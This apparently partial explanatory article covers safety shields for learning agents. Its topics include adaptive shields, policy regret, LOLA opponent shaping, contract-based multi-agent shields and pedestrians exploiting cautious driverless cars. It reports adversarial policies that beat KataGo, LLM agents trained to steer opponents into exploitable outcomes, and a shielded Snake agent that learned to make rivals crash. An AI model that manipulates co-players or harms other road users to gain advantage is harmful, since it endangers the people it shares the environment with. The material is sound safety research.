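Adding a margin for limited data doesn't help. With 900 old encounters, the interval method of Galesloot and colleagues puts *y* between about 3.5% and 16.5%, and even the top of that range gives a risk of only 8%. More old data would narrow the interval. Adding new encounters to the old counts helps, but slowly. Even if the forklift stops learning when *y* reaches 40%, the pooled estimate needs 450 new encounters to reach 20%, the level at which the shield starts to block. By then the robot has gone in about 45 times, with nine expected collisions.

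### Shields that learn their model during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* automates the refitting. The designer supplies only the list of possible transitions. The method counts how often each one occurs while the ego agent trains, and after every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the transition probabilities and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

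This works well when the dangers don't change. In a test where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at every step, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive one. In another test, where the agent visits checkpoints around a gravity well, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 99.2% to 3.9% with the adaptive shield, but the average reward also fell, from 30.35 to 8.27.

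The paper explicitly assumes a static environment, and its guarantees depend on this. It compares three ways of estimating the probabilities. Only one guarantees, from finite data, that its intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. All three approach the true probabilities as visits to each transition grow without limit. Both results require the true probabilities to stay fixed. The estimates keep all old counts, so with a learning forklift they become an average over every policy the forklift has had. This is the pooled estimate that needed 450 encounters to catch up.

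Only one of the five test environments contains another moving agent, an aircraft that changes altitude at random and does not learn. The model took longest to improve there. Updating the shield more often made the final policy less safe. It was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes with an update every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% with one every 2,000. According to the paper, safety is poor in this environment because the agent finds an imperfect route early and gathers most of its data there, which makes that route look safer than others it has hardly tried. The shield then keeps the agent on it.

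The method partly counters this by letting the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random, which it does on 5% of its steps. This exploration keeps providing data on blocked actions, but it also causes some accidents. In a static environment, the designer can stop it once the estimates are good enough, but with a learning co-player it could never stop, because an action that was dangerous last month may be safe now. Each new shield also gives the ego agent what is in effect a new environment, which is why rewards dipped after the first update in three environments. The shield changes how the ego agent behaves, so a co-player that learns from the ego agent would face a new environment too.

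Discarding old data can only partly fix this. Suppose *y* drifts by 0.1 percentage points per encounter, which would take it from 10% to 40% in 300 encounters. An estimate from the latest *N* encounters lags behind by about *N*/2 × 0.1 points, while its statistical margin shrinks as *N* grows. At the same confidence level as before, the sum of the lag and the margin is smallest when *N* is about 156. The margin is then about 16 points and the lag about 8, so the shield has to allow for an error of about 23 points in *y*, which started at only 10%.

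Two other methods address environments that change. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that every executed action stays within the current safety limits, provided a feasible fallback action exists. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on the dangerous period just after the environment changes, and adjusts what its shield allows according to whether the agent can adapt in time. Its shield filters actions by their predicted safety cost, so a wrong forecast of the co-player can still let a dangerous action through.

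A worst-case shield avoids the problem, because learning changes which moves a co-player prefers but not which moves it can make. Pranger and Könighofer tested one in a grid world where an adversary tries to catch the agent. With the risk threshold at zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the adversary, without any forecast of the adversary's moves. The drawback is the same excessive caution as in the corridor.

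### Scoring an alternative that the co-player never saw

A designer who suspects a shield is too strict will want to know how a bolder policy would have done. The standard measure in online learning is regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed alternative. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this measure loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts.

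They let the loss in round *t* depend on everything the learner has done so far, and write it as *f*ₜ(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ). Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with

Σ *f*ₜ(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ₋₁, *y*),

where *y* is the alternative action. The opponent in this comparison has reacted to the learner's real history, yet the learner somehow plays *y* in every round. No such situation can occur. Policy regret compares the learner's loss with Σ *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*), which is the loss if the learner had played *y* from the start and the opponent had reacted to that.

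Suppose the forklift goes in unless the robot went in last time. In each encounter, the robot loses 0.5 if it waits, 1 if both go in (because of an emergency stop, say), and nothing if it goes in while the forklift waits. Over 1,000 encounters, a robot that always waits loses 500. Ordinary regret compares this with going in every time while holding the forklift's actions fixed. The forklift went in every time, so the robot would have lost 1,000, and waiting has zero ordinary regret. But if the robot had always gone in, the forklift would have waited after the first encounter and the robot would have lost only 1, so the policy regret of waiting is 499.

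The guarantee behind a performatively stable mixture of behaviour models is about ordinary regret, so it doesn't protect against this mistake. A learner can even achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action to which the opponent always responds by causing the maximum loss, then keeps playing it. Every alternative would do just as badly against those same responses, so the regret stops growing.

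Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret. For any learner, some opponent makes it grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the learner's first action is a particular one, the opponent in their proof imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does.

If the opponent's reaction depends only on the last *m* rounds, the learner can limit its policy regret by holding each action for a batch of more than *m* rounds and treating the batch's average loss as a single observation. The learner's earlier actions still affect the opponent during the first *m* rounds of a batch, but the remaining rounds show its response to the new action. If an ordinary algorithm's regret grows as the square root of *T*, the number of rounds, the policy regret of its batched version grows as *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000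 instead of 1,000, which is still only 1% of the maximum loss.

For the robot, this means trying the bolder policy for weeks instead of once. A shield would have to allow all of these encounters, including the early ones in which the forklift still expects the robot to wait. The short-memory assumption is also doubtful for a co-player that learns, because its current policy depends on all its past updates.

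*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that in some settings, low external regret forces high policy regret, and vice versa. Both can be low when the opponent is a self-interested learner using a suitable algorithm.

### Learning that anticipates the next update

Policy regret measures how much a learner loses by ignoring how the co-player adapts. A learner can also include that adaptation in its own updates. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA, as a way to shape what another agent learns.

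An ordinary, or naive, learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. With *V*₁(*x*, *y*) as its expected reward, it changes its own parameter *x* in the direction that raises *V*₁ while *y* stays put. LOLA instead maximises *V*₁(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), where Δ*y* is the step a naive co-player would take next, η × ∂*V*₂/∂*y*, and η is the co-player's learning rate. This adds a term to the update:

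∂*V*₁/∂*x* + η · (∂*V*₁/∂*y*) · (∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*y*).

The second-to-last factor is how much the co-player's next step matters to the learner, and the last is how much a change in *x* alters that step.

In the corridor game, *V*₁ = *x*(1 − 5*y*) and *V*₂ = *y*(1 − 5*x*). Suppose both vehicles go in 30% of the time. A naive robot finds ∂*V*₁/∂*x* = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and learns to wait more. With η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × (−1.5) × (−5) = 0.75, so the total is +0.25 and a LOLA robot learns to go in more. It accepts a lower reward now because going in more often teaches the forklift to wait.

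Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Two naive learners ended up defecting and earned about −2 each per round. Two LOLA learners discovered tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, and so cooperated. LOLA also earned the highest average reward in a tournament against other learning algorithms. It still worked when the learner had to estimate the other agent's policy from its behaviour.

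LOLA's weak point is its assumption that the other agent is naive. If two identical LOLA vehicles in the corridor game each start with a 30% chance of going in, each tries to teach the other to wait. Both settle at going in 40% of the time, so they meet inside in 16% of encounters. Two naive learners with the same start would settle at 20% and meet in 4%. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and looks for update rules in which each agent's assumption about the other is true. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores a convergence guarantee by blending LOLA with a more cautious rule that predicts the other's step without trying to influence it. *LOQA* (2024) drops the learning step and assumes that the opponent favours the actions it currently values most.

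Language models can do this too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained agents that steered their opponents towards exploitable outcomes in competitive games, including Chicken, the game that the merging car and the driver play. In cooperative games the same method improved the joint result. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models against a varied set of co-players. The models learned to work out a best response within a single episode, without any change to their weights. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they put on one another led to cooperation. A co-player's behaviour can therefore change even when its weights are frozen, so the shield's state would have to include the history of the encounter.

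A shield could use LOLA's forecast to calculate the risk at *y* + Δ*y*. If the forklift is at 10% and its next step adds 5 percentage points, the shield would use 15% and get a risk of 7.5%. This keeps the model one update ahead instead of several behind, but the designer needs to know the forklift's reward and learning rate, which another company may not disclose.

### A shield on every agent

If the designer, or several designers together, can put a shield on the forklift as well, there is less to forecast. The simplest version is one central shield that checks the joint action of all agents. It can let the robot in exactly when the forklift waits. But it must communicate with every agent at every step, and the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent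 Systems*, tried to compute one for a line of three cars, two of them controlled. They stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the computation done.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) introduces factored shielding, which divides the space into regions and gives each its own shield. An agent crossing a border needs approval from the shields on both sides. The paper proves that every joint action stays safe, but neighbouring shields have to resolve conflicts, for instance when one allows an agent to leave and the other blocks it from entering. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the resulting caution with a shield that blocks one robot's move because it predicts that another robot will not get into the neighbouring region. In the 2023 paper's own method, shields merge when robots come close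 to each other. Brorholt and colleagues object that these shields look only a few steps ahead and so cannot guarantee safety indefinitely.

Both designs need communication while the agents are moving. Without it, each shield must choose its agent's permitted actions separately, and every combination of permitted actions must be safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only (1, 1) is unsafe. In the corridor, 1 means going in. If each shield allows only what is safe against anything the other agent might do, both agents must always choose 0, even if the team would do best with (1, 0).

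### Promises in place of forecasts

Adalat and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a promise that the second agent will always choose 0. The second agent's shield enforces the promise, so the first agent's shield can allow 1. In the corridor, if the forklift's shield keeps it out during the robot's delivery hours, the robot's shield doesn't need *y*. The forklift can keep learning, because learning only changes its preferences among the actions its shield permits.

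Brorholt and colleagues showed how to chain such promises. In their main example, ten cars drive in a line, and each of the nine behind the leader must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres from the car in front. Every second, each car brakes, coasts or accelerates. Only the last car can meet this requirement by itself. Each of the other eight might be hit from behind, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control its distance. So the shields of these eight cars assume that the car behind will not hit them, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this.

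The promises must follow an order to avoid a circular argument, in which each car is safe only because the other is. The last car relies on no other car, the car ahead of it relies on the last car, and so on up the line. The leader has no shield and changes speed at random, and the car behind it must be safe whatever the leader does within its limits.

A central shield could be computed only after the maximum gap was cut to 50 metres, and it took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. With the full 200-metre gap, computing the separate shields took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield was used for all nine cars. The shielded cars had no safety violations in testing.

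The promises also make learning easier. Since no car will be hit from behind, each car's best policy depends only on the traffic ahead, so Brorholt and colleagues trained the cars one at a time from the front. Each car learned behind cars whose policies were already final, so its environment was stationary. The cars were trained to minimize the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, which averaged 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best unshielded policy from a standard multi-agent algorithm reached 16,854, but only by driving very close and risking a crash.

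Some tasks have no such order. In one test by Adalat and colleagues, two agents stand on pressure plates that hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back. A shield that allows for the plate holders leaving their plates must keep the runner out of the doorways, but it can let the runner through if they promise to stay.

To allow promises that depend on one another, Adalat and colleagues check the whole set of promises, which they call a contract, at once. The check begins with all states in which no promise is broken. It keeps a state only if each agent can be given its own set of permitted actions so that every combination of their actions leads to a remaining state, and it repeats this until no more states are removed. If the starting state remains, the contract is safe. The search for contracts is automatic, whereas Brorholt and colleagues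 wrote their promises by hand and call finding them an art. For a platoon of three cars, the automatic search examined 12,001 candidate contracts and certified 22.

During training, an algorithm switches between certified contracts, favouring those that have recently produced the most reward. Older scores count for less because the agents' policies are still changing. This nonstationarity remains a problem for reward but no longer affects safety. In three of the six test environments, no ordinary separate shields existed for the chosen safety rule. In the other three, contracts produced more reward than ordinary shields and nearly as much as a version with central control.

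What agents can see also limits shields that work without communication. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) had agents, each with a target to reach, move at random among obstacles on a small grid. They compared a cautious shield, which mostly keeps agents where they are, with a permissive one. The table gives their results on a 4 × 4 grid. A shield fails when no action it can offer is sure to be safe.

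| Agents | Cells each agent can see around it | Shield | Collisions | Shield failures | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

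The shields prevented every collision, but the zeros in the collision figures need to be read alongside the failure column. Those figures leave out what would happen after a shield fails, when a real vehicle would still have to act.

### When one agent has no shield

A guarantee that depends on other agents' promises holds only while they keep them. The structure of the proof determines how many agents lose their guarantees when one breaks its promise. In the ordered scheme, each car relies only on the cars behind it. If the fifth car from the back loses its shield, the cars in front of it lose their guarantees, but the four behind keep theirs because their shields already allow for anything the cars ahead might do. In a circular contract, the proof requires every agent to choose a permitted action at every step, so a single lapse ends the guarantee for all of them. For example, if a plate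 holder walks off while the runner is beyond the door, the runner's shield can't restore the way back. Adalat and colleagues switch contracts only between episodes, because an agent that switched early would no longer be keeping the promise the others rely on.

Only one of these groups of experiments, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024), left some agents unshielded on purpose. It used soft shields, which make rule-breaking actions less likely in proportion to their risk. For example, if an agent would enter half the time, and entering is 80% safe while waiting is fully safe, the shield lowers the chance of entering to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9, or 44%. The rules required cooperation, so "safe" here means obeying a norm.

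In one game, agents on a grid can gather plants alone for a small reward or hunt a stag together for a large one, with a penalty for hunting alone. Two unshielded agents caught 0.09 stags per episode on average, and two with a strong shield caught 77. Chatterji and Acar also tested groups of five, and the catch rose with each agent they shielded, from none to all five. The effect was strongest when all five shared the same neural networks. With two agents shielded, groups that shared everything already cooperated far more than groups that shared less.

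This is weak evidence that shielded robots will make unrelated agents behave safely. An unshielded agent that shares a network with shielded ones learns directly from their updates, whereas another company's forklift would not. When agents do not share a network, the rise in catch may come mostly from the shielded agents, since the totals do not separate the two groups. In a second game, where agents could contribute to a common fund, the shields forced some agents to contribute even when doing so lost money, and average reward fell as the number of shielded agents rose. An unshielded agent could keep its money and still take a share of the fund.

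If a co-player won't carry a shield, the safe course is to treat it as part of the environment and guard against every move it can make, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the leading car. Relying on a promise that nothing enforces means assuming that the co-player will never make a certain move. If the forklift has only agreed to stay out, and does so in 99% of encounters, the robot's shield calculates that going in carries no risk when the true risk is 0.5%. The forklift's next update can also change that rate of 99%.

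## Agents that take advantage of a shield

The learning forklift entered the corridor more often because the robot was cautious. A shield that always makes the robot back off has the same effect, even if the forklift's software has no information about the shield. People can also learn in a few encounters that the robot will back off.

### When one player always gives way

The merging car and the driver played a game of chicken, in which going is the better choice only if the other side gives way. A pedestrian at a crossing without lights and an approaching car play the same game. The payoffs below are invented, with the pedestrian's listed first.

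| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If human drivers fail to stop 3% of the time because they are distracted or in a hurry, stepping out has an expected value of 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−100) = −2.03, so the pedestrian waits. The expected value is zero when drivers fail to stop 1 time in 101, or just under 1%.

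With a shield that always stops the car in time, stepping out is worth 1 to the pedestrian and waiting is worth 0, so the pedestrian's best response is to step out every time. The car's planner can't discourage this because the shield blocks the only action that would. If each stop delays the car by ten seconds, thirty pedestrians delay it by five minutes.

A worst-case shield loses time in this way but stays safe. A probabilistic shield may not stay safe, because its behaviour model comes from logs of pedestrians who were still wary. If the model gives pedestrians a 2% chance of stepping out and half of them now do, the car may approach crossings too fast. Refitting the model makes the car slow down earlier, which makes stepping out even safer. Repeated refitting can end with a performatively stable model that correctly predicts that everyone will step out.

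### A city of cars that always stop

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied the game of chicken to city streets. His summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians today usually give way to cars, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or inattentive. A driverless car is never drunk or inattentive, and it follows the law, so anyone who leaves it enough room to brake can cross at will. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and driverless cars could cut in front of one another.

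Millard-Ball therefore expects driverless cars to be slow in dense cities. In *Pedestrians walk freely in a world of self-driving cars* (2016), a university press release, he writes that riding in one would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Planners might respond by fencing off the roadway and fining jaywalkers, or they might hand the streets over to people on foot. Travellers might also go back to driving themselves because it is faster. According to TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*, he thinks none of these outcomes may wholly prevail. Handing over the streets would suit pedestrians very well, so whether their behaviour counts as exploitation depends partly on whose time matters.

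The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self-driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that while driverless cars are rare, pedestrians may wait because they can't tell which cars are driverless. In the game above, a pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart should step out only once about two-thirds of them are driverless, since the average failure rate then falls below 1%. This protection is temporary, and it disappears if people can recognise the cars by their sensors or company colours.

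The law could also change the payoffs, but only if somebody enforces it. A 20-point fine imposed on one offender in ten lowers an offender's payoff by 2 points on average, more than the 1 point gained by stepping out.

Norms may also lead people to wait, out of courtesy or because pushing in front of cars looks rude. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome crossing calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate, and notes that only residents learn a city's customs. These customs do restrain people, but they also seem to adjust to how local drivers behave, so over several years they offer little protection against the outcome Millard-Ball predicts.

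### How people treat driverless cars so far

There is little evidence that other agents take advantage of a shield, and some of it suggests the opposite. In the largest field comparison, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 recordings made by Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes in front of another vehicle, and measured the gap between the two.

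| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, similar speeds only | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers typically left Waymo's cars about two metres less room, but the most dangerous gaps were rarer. These drivers could be counting on the car to brake, or they could have correctly judged that its braking makes a shorter gap safe. The recordings don't show their intentions. Alhuraish and colleagues also note that Waymo's cars keep longer following distances, which may create the space for these lane changes. The data set dates from a 2021 paper, when fewer drivers had encountered a driverless car.

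One recommendation is that planners add a buffer of at least two metres. But the longer gap would give other drivers more room to cut in, so the buffer could cause some of the behaviour it is meant to absorb. Only a road trial could show whether it does.

In simulator studies, people respond to how an automated car drives, but not all in the same way. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers' responses differed significantly between cars that yielded, cars that did not, and cars that responded to the driver. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants who noticed a difference in the automated cars were split almost evenly between those who sped up and merged ahead and those who kept their distance, especially when the cars seemed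 reckless.

People's reactions to a car can also change with experience. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested a car that tried to make human drivers slow down. Over repeated encounters, online participants passed it more and more often instead of yielding, and people in a driving simulator learned to anticipate and avoid it. They were resisting a pushy car rather than exploiting a timid one, but the result shows that measurements of how people react can quickly become outdated.

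The most direct test with pedestrians is Soni and Fox (2026), *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. Each of 27 people crossed the path of a real driverless vehicle 20 times. The vehicle played a repeated version of chicken, choosing every half second between full and half speed. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, the pedestrians had to take tiny steps, and an operator on board could cut the power.

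Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. The experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close, so that share does not predict who would go first on a street. Soni and Fox also used when pedestrians slowed down to estimate how bad a collision seemed to them. In the best fit, a collision was as bad as a three-second delay, though anyone would consider being hit by a car far worse. Their explanations include the low speeds and the operator's presence.

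The operator made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The people involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. The operator was in effect a shield, and these people took more risk because they knew the operator was there. But three cases are very few, and the experiment had no vehicle that always yielded for comparison.

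By contrast, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports a survey in which pedestrians said they would be more cautious in front of automated cars than human-driven ones in all but one scenario. It suggests the exception arose because people may expect automated cars to obey traffic rules more strictly, which is Millard-Ball's mechanism. The survey answers may also reflect unfamiliarity with automated cars that wears off. None of these studies followed pedestrians on public streets as they got used to driverless cars.

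Operators have begun to change their cars anyway. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, says the company has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian noticed that a Waymo car started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. The change is only indirect support for Millard-Ball, because over-caution can disrupt traffic even if nobody exploits it.

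### Opponents trained against a fixed Go program

The people in these studies had a few minutes to find a weakness, but software can practise against a fixed policy for as long as its designers will pay for the computing time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat that copy. The adversary won more than 97% of games.

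The adversary won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Its main method was to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the group. The same method worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on positions taken from known attacks. The second alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network. The researchers trained fresh adversaries against each finished program.

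| Defence | Against the attacks it was trained on | Best new adversary's win rate | New adversary's computing cost, relative to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions | Never lost to the original adversary | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | 90% | 26% |
| Different neural network | – | Still lost to ring attacks | – |

Defending against a known attack worked, but it did not protect against small variations that a human beginner could handle. An adversary that used less than 5% as much computation as the second defence still won 81% of its games when KataGo searched at a moderate depth. The defence did help when KataGo searched more deeply, making attacks take more computation to train.

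Patching a shield after each incident is much like the first defence. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should have been an easy case for the defender, because there are few legal moves and the program was already far stronger than its attackers. Unlike the Go attackers, most road users want to get through rather than cause a crash, which helps the shield.

Against an exact worst-case shield, an exploiter can make the robot stand still but can't force a collision. If the shield relies on a neural network, the exploiter can search for situations where the network is wrong.

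### Snakes that learned to cut off their rivals

A shield can also help its own agent take advantage of others. In two-player Snake, a snake can win by making the other snake crash into it. Könighofer and colleagues trained two neural-network agents with different rewards. The conservative one earned 30 points for an apple and 100 for winning the race for apples, but nothing for cutting off its rival. The reckless one earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie.

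The conservative agent avoided its rival and collected apples. The reckless agent, in all three versions trained with a shield, paid little attention to apples and tried to make the other snake crash. The reward was designed to encourage this, so the shield was not the only cause, but it did remove much of the danger. Suppose, with invented odds, that an attempted cut-off wins 100 points half the time and loses 100 points 30% of the time because the ego snake crashes. Without a shield, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 20 points on average. If the shield prevents the crashes and the wins stay the same, it is worth 50. An agent that could expect 40 points from eating apples would then switch to attempting cut-offs.

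The reckless agents also came to depend on the shield. The next table shows wins in 1,000 games after training. Some shields also penalized the learner 100 points for each blocked action, to teach it to avoid danger itself.

| How the agent trained | Wins with no shield in play | Wins with a shield in play |
|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 870 | 913 |
| With a strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| With a strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
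| With a lenient shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the shield was active during play, the four agents performed almost equally. Without it, the agents that had trained behind a shield won fewer games and crashed more often than the one that had learned from its own crashes.

### What a safety requirement should cover

The Snake shield's safety requirement lists three events: the two heads collide, the ego snake's head hits its own body, or its head hits the other snake's body. It omits the other snake's head hitting the ego snake's body, which is what happens when the ego snake successfully cuts the other off. That is fair in a game where the other snake's crash counts as a win. But a car with the equivalent requirement could cut in so sharply that the driver behind swerves into a barrier, and its shield would register no violation. Forbidding every collision that involves the car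 would not prevent this, because the car itself does not hit anything.

A worst-case shield can't require that nobody nearby ever crashes, because another driver could always hit a barrier unprovoked, so no action would count as safe. A more workable rule is that the ego agent must always leave each co-player at least one safe move. This rules out the snake's cut-off without predicting the other snake's move. But it still allows a car to force another driver to brake hard, and a distracted driver may not brake in time.

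A stricter rule limits the risk that the ego agent adds:

added risk of *a* = *P*(a co-player crashes | do(*a*)) − *P*(a co-player crashes | do(safest available action)).

If cutting in raises the chance that the driver behind hits the barrier from 0.1% to 0.6%, the added risk is 0.5 percentage points. This rule needs a model of how other drivers react to the ego car. A forecast that ignores the ego car would put the chance at 0.1% whether or not the ego car cuts in, so the added risk would always be zero.

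### Making a shield harder to exploit

Several remedies give other people a reason to wait, but each adds its own risk. The most direct is to yield less predictably. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) argue that driverless vehicles may need to pose a credible threat of hitting people or imposing some smaller penalty on them. In the model that Soni and Fox tested, both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will.

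In the crossing game, the threat works if the car fails to stop slightly more than 1% of the time. Pedestrians who knew this and calculated correctly would not step out, but children, distracted people and visitors still would. If 10,000 of them did so across a city in a day, the cars would hit about 100. A shield is meant to prevent such collisions, so deliberately causing them is not a serious option.

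Smaller penalties are more plausible. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close may deter people without any contact. If the pedestrian loses 5 points for a near miss instead of 100, the car must cause near misses in more than a sixth of cases to make waiting worthwhile. Frequent near misses leave less room for braking errors, and they frighten people who never meant to exploit anything.

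Commitment means making it clear early that the vehicle will go. It fails badly if the other side commits too, since both then get −100. A car can limit the danger by committing only while the other person still has a safe move and the car can still stop. Moving off promptly once a pedestrian has cleared the front of the car is a mild form of commitment, because it saves time without threatening anyone.

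External measures such as fines and fences do not change how the shield brakes. They shift the burden onto pedestrians, who must take longer routes or accept more policing. They can also lead designers to assume that everyone will comply. A shield that lets the car go faster because crossing there is illegal depends on pedestrians obeying a law that nothing enforces in the moment.

Shared rules, such as a traffic light or taking turns, settle who goes first. When the drivers are human, people on foot mostly obey a light because walking out on red risks the −100. In front of a car that always stops, walking out on red earns 1 and waiting earns 0, so people have little reason to obey the light unless a fine or a strong custom supports it. The shield must still be able to stop the car for people who ignore the light, so the car cannot take full advantage of its right of way.
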